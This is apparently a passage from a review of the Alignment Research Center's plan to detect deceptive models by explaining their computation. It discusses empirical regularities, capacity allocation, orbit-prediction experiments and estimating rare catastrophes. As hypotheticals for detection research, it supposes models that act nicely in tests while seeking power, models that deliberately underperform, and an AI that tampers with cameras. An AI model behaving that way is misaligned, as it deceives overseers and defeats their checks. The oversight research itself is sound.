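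A test that detects failures of search must limit the explainer's compute and specify what it can observe. ARC has suggested a version of the backdoor game in which the defender sees all the computation the attacker did, as an analogy for watching training. If the defender still lost, a complete record of that computation would not be enough even in this simple setting. ARC does not appear to have published any results on this version.

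## Structure that comes from the training data

A network's loss depends on data from outside the network as well as on its weights, whereas whether a circuit has P depends only on the circuit. So even an explainer with access to the whole training run cannot deduce the loss from the weights alone.

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, follows "Barack" with "Obama". Suppose it gives "Obama" a probability of 90%. One could in principle deduce that figure from the weights, but not whether it is a good prediction. The loss is about 0.15 bits if the next word is "Obama", and about 20 bits if it is a word the model gave a one-in-a-million chance. How often each happens depends on what people write. They write "Obama" because Americans elected him president in 2008, and the causes of that election are not in the network. ARC's researchers call this an empirical regularity, a fact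 about the training data that a network has learned and that nothing inside the network explains further.

### Where to stop explaining

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, argued after leaving that its plan is most likely to fail because of empirical regularities. An explainer has to accept some of them as given, or it would need a history of the world to account for one word. But if a model behaves nicely in tests whenever the prompt asks it to, the explainer could accept that too, as one more pattern in the data. This would defeat the purpose, because a model that is only waiting for a chance to seize power would show the same pattern. For such a model, Matolcsi wants the explainer to find that the model seeks power and that acting nicely in tests helps it gain power.

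In 2025 ARC hoped for a score that would measure how much each part of a model's behavior matters, rather than a sharp line between the two kinds of fact. The explainer would have a compute budget, set as a percentage of training compute, and would start with whatever was most important and easiest to explain. By the time it used up the budget, it should have explained everything that could hide deception. Matolcsi calls the problem of using this budget on the right things "capacity allocation", and he knew of no solution.

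His main example is a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. By most intuitive standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that just lists them. An explainer rewarded for such depth might therefore try to rediscover Newton's theory, which the model never learned. This could take arbitrarily more compute than training, and the explainer might run out of compute before it reached anything relevant to deception.

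One could tell the explainer to ignore the outside world and explain only the model's own thinking. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can separate the two cleanly. He also expects a model's thinking to contain many regularities that the model could not account for, as human psychology does. The explainer should presumably explain only what the model understands, but he worries that this treats the model too much like a person. For example, it makes little sense to ask what a tiny network that finds the second-largest number "understands".

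ARC also considered working backwards from a catastrophe detector. The explainer would have to account for the detector's output, so it would focus on the parts of the model that affect that output. Matolcsi reports that ARC had no actual plan for tracing back through the detector to find which parts those are.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

An experiment on a real network comes close to the gravity example. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, even in systems it had not seen. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar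 systems, and in three of these formulas the force did not depend on distance. For a comparison model that received the planets' masses, positions and velocities directly, the search produced Newton's law every time.

An explainer that derived Newton's law from this training data would have found a true fact about the simulator, but the network does not seem to use that law.

The right explanation can also differ between networks that learn from the same kind of data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained transformers on simulated orbits and varied how many past positions each was given. When a network was given 100 positions, a linear formula could recover the shape of the orbit's ellipse from its activations almost perfectly, but the force less accurately. When it was given only two, the formula could recover the force almost perfectly, but the ellipse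 less accurately. The networks given more positions also made better long-range predictions, so good predictions don't show that a network has learned the deeper law.

Neither experiment settles how these networks work. Vafa and colleagues tested what their network did after further training, and Liu and colleagues' linear formulas show that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Still, both experiments support Matolcsi's point that an explainer should follow what the network has learned, which may be much less than one could learn from the data.

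### Copying what gradient descent treats as basic

Gradient descent also has to work within limited capacity. A network has too few weights to store a separate fact for every object that falls, such as apples and pears, but it does have to memorize that "Obama" follows "Barack". No one specifies which facts the network should memorize and which it should derive from something more general. Gradient descent arrives at a workable division by lowering the loss.

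One hope in 2025 was that the explainer's loss could mirror this process. The explainer would then treat a fact as basic only to the extent that gradient descent did. If the network stored the falling apples and the Moon's orbit as separate facts, so would the explainer. But a deceptive model's good behavior would not count as basic. The model produces that behavior by reasoning about how to deceive, so the explainer would have to include that reasoning.

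Gradient descent allocates capacity to whatever improves performance, and deception need not improve it, since an honest model and a deceptive one can have the same training loss. The explainer would have to explain deception reliably even though it doesn't affect the loss, without using capacity on the many other details that don't affect it either. Nobody proposed a loss that would do this. The hope that one might exist rested on the fact that ordinary training works better than one might have expected.

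### Explaining all of the computation

In 2026, Christiano replied that ARC had changed its position. It had earlier expected to treat some logical facts as empirical regularities, for example that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. This had worried him, because if the value of a queen needs no explanation, it is hard to say why "the model tells the truth" should need one. ARC now thinks an explainer should explain everything in a purely computational system, and accept facts as given only when they concern inputs from an unknown distribution.

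Chess between two programs is purely computational, because the rules, the programs and the known probabilities of any random choices determine how often each side wins from a given position. In Christiano's example, a network is 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent if it loses its queen. A mechanistic estimator should be able to deduce this figure without records of past games, and more accurately than one could measure it by playing games with the same compute.

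In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers a network that sometimes decides not to play well. An estimator using such an explanation would give the network a lower chance of winning in those games, because the explanation has to include the mechanism by which trying leads to winning. Its output would never directly include the fact that the network isn't trying. Christiano expects a takeover attempt to show up similarly, as a jump in the estimated probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong.

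Chess avoids the problem of unknown inputs, but Christiano expects a chess network to be as hard to explain as a language model. A chess network would be a fair test of whether ARC can explain computation, because ARC could not attribute a failure to empirical regularities.

The new position also removes much of the capacity allocation problem, because the advice now covers all the structure in the network instead of selected behaviors. Christiano concedes that the explainer must still choose which facts about the data to record, and he wants these to be roughly the facts the model has learned. Since gradient descent learns by lowering the loss, he proposes that the explainer learn everything about the data needed to predict the loss. That should include at least everything the model could have learned.

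This is a good answer to the gravity example as long as the explainer can stop there. If two separate facts about apples and the Moon are enough to predict the loss, the explainer does not need Newton's law. But Christiano also wants the recorded facts to be as simple as possible, and one law may be simpler than two facts. Suppose each fact takes 50 bits to record and the law behind both takes 60. The law is 40 bits shorter than the two facts together, but finding it by guessing all 60 bits at once would take about 10^18 tries. Failing to find the law does no harm, but searching for it could use up the available compute, so an explainer that favors short descriptions also needs a rule for when to stop searching. The words "at least" do not provide one, because they do not limit how much more than the model the explainer might try to learn.

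### Why "the model behaves nicely" is not a simple fact

Christiano's preference for simple facts is a better answer to the other half of Matolcsi's objection. A small set of a model's parameters represents the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". But "this model always behaves nicely when asked" is a fact about the whole model, and he estimates that it is about as complicated as the model itself. Treating it as a fact about the data would mean supposing something like a world that picks inputs at random and discards those on which the model would misbehave. A description of that world would have to contain the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, no sensible learning method would choose this hypothesis over a simpler one.

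Christiano hopes instead for a long list of small facts about the data, from which the explainer can deduce the model's performance by analyzing its weights. Suppose every test prompt contains a certain phrase, and the model behaves well only when the phrase is present. The explainer may take from the data the short fact that the phrase is always there, but it must work out from the weights how the phrase affects the model's behavior. If only half of the prompts in real use contain the phrase, one can change that fact and recalculate the estimate, and the estimated rate of bad behavior will rise. An explainer that had only recorded the good behavior would have no basis for changing its estimate.

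If someone trains a network on the values of a completely random function, the explainer can only list those values, because they have no simpler description. Christiano does not think such lists can hide misalignment, because a misaligned model has to do interesting internal work, such as planning, and the results of that work are facts about computation. This seems right for a model that plans its deception, but is less clear for a harmful habit that a model has copied directly from its data. Even then, the estimator should still be able to deduce from the weights how often the habit appears.

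The reply gives a principled reason to treat "Obama" and good behavior differently, which ARC lacked in 2025. But that reason depends on having a full explanation of the computation. Christiano acknowledges that this requirement makes the agenda look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. ARC has not completed those steps even for AlgZoo.

### A Gaussian input with an unknown mean

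No analysis of a model's weights can determine how often people ask it for help with homework and how often for relationship advice, so someone has to count actual requests. Relying on such counts seems to conflict with the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) rule against assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. In ARC's 2026 overview, Winer answers that gradient descent has heavily optimized the model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimized nature's parameters in this way. He therefore considers it safe to learn about the data from samples, provided that the analysis of the model remains mechanistic.

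His simplest case has a single input x, drawn from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with a known variance σ² and an unknown mean μ. The task is to estimate the average of a function f(x) from T samples of x. Ordinary sampling runs f on every sample and averages the results, with an expected squared error of Var f(x)/T. The mechanistic method uses the samples only to estimate μ and calculates the average of f over a Gaussian with that estimated mean.

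Let g(μ) be the true average of f when the mean is μ. The average of the samples misses μ by an amount with variance σ²/T, so for large T the squared error of the mechanistic method is about g′(μ)²σ²/T. For a Gaussian, the slope g′(μ) equals Cov(f(x), x)/σ². Dividing one error by the other gives

mechanistic squared error / sampling squared error ≈ Corr(f(x), x)².

A squared correlation is at most 1, so for large T the mechanistic method is at least as accurate as the other. The two methods tie only if f is a straight line. Both errors shrink in proportion to 1/T, but the mechanistic error has a smaller constant factor, as the Alignment Research Center's overview states.

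The gain can be large for rare events. Let σ = 1, let the true mean be 0, and let f be 1 if x is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The true average of f is about 0.00135. With 1,000 samples, ordinary sampling is typically off by 0.00116, almost as much as the average itself. The mechanistic method is typically off by 0.00014, or about 10%. If the threshold is 5 instead of 3, the true average is about 1 in 3.5 million. Almost certainly, none of the 1,000 samples will be above 5, so ordinary sampling will estimate 0, while the mechanistic method will typically be off by about 16%.

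These gains depend on the input being Gaussian. Suppose that one input in 10,000 comes from another source and always equals 6. The probability that an input exceeds 5 is then about 350 times as high as the Gaussian calculation gives, yet a sample of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing none from that source. This can happen even if nobody selected the data to mislead. An estimate of a rare catastrophe can therefore be wrong because the data lacks a rare kind of input, however accurate the estimator's analysis of the model is.

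Winer accepts that the method probably needs some prior assumption about the input distribution. For more realistic data, he suggests assuming that the inputs come from a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into samples such as images. This requires learning the network's parameters from data, which is a much bigger task than estimating one mean. Christiano writes in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that ARC will need learned hypotheses to describe the real world, and that these have to generalize well. So ARC's plan still depends on ordinary generalization about the world, though not about the model under study.

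Combining a trained generator of this kind with the model and a catastrophe detector gives a single program, and finding that program's average output is a purely mathematical problem. ARC's researchers considered this in 2025 but recognized that it only moves the problem to the generator, which has also learned from real data. Under the 2026 position, an estimator could extract the link between "Barack" and "Obama" from the generator's weights like any other structure. Whether the generator matches the world would still be an empirical question.

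ARC has hardly tested any of this. Winer says it has spent "very little time" on real data, although he now sees a series of well-defined technical questions in what used to be a problem nobody knew how to approach. Wu and colleagues list real input distributions as a key open challenge because their method needs an exact formula for the distribution. Christiano feels fairly confident about this part and thinks ARC could test it quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings. That order of work is sensible, but it means his confidence rests on a one-dimensional example and informal arguments.

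### Tools, people and other models

A model's success can also depend on things outside it that respond to what it does. If a model writes and runs Python code, an explanation of its success has to include the fact that the interpreter works. If it searches the web or talks to people, the explanation has to include something about the web or people. Matolcsi recalls that ARC wanted the explanation to contain as much information about these things as the model does. He could not see how this fitted with the aim of explaining the model's real success rate, rather than the model's own estimate of it.

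Christiano answers that the explanation should concern the real success rate and take facts about the environment as given, for example that a calculator returns the right answer to whatever expression the model types. The explainer would represent these facts as flexibly as a neural network does, and learn them by predicting the intermediate quantities that matter for the model's performance. This resolves Matolcsi's puzzle in principle. But a calculator is an easy case because it works the same way whoever uses it.

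People and AI systems are harder to treat as part of nature. Matolcsi points out that we often explain events by someone's goals and competence. For example, we expect a shop to have food on its shelves because the staff's job is to stock them and they do it well, even if we know nothing about the deliveries. But suppose an AI guards a diamond, and we explain why the cameras show the diamond by saying that the AI wants them to and is competent. That explanation is equally true of an AI that protects the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras. The same problem arises if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the job.

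Christiano agrees that a model that builds another AI may be as unsure as people are about whether the new AI is safe. ARC does not promise that an aligned model will solve this problem, and would offer the model the same techniques it offers human researchers.

This leaves a gap in Winer's argument about nature. He makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in the training data, but a second AI is a more ordinary exception. Training has also optimized that AI to look good, so learning about it only from samples of its behavior is what ARC's rule forbids for the model under study. If the developers trained both models, they could run an explainer alongside each and analyze the two as one computation. If the second model belongs to another company, the developers will probably have neither its weights nor its training record, and may only be able to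 get samples of its behavior.
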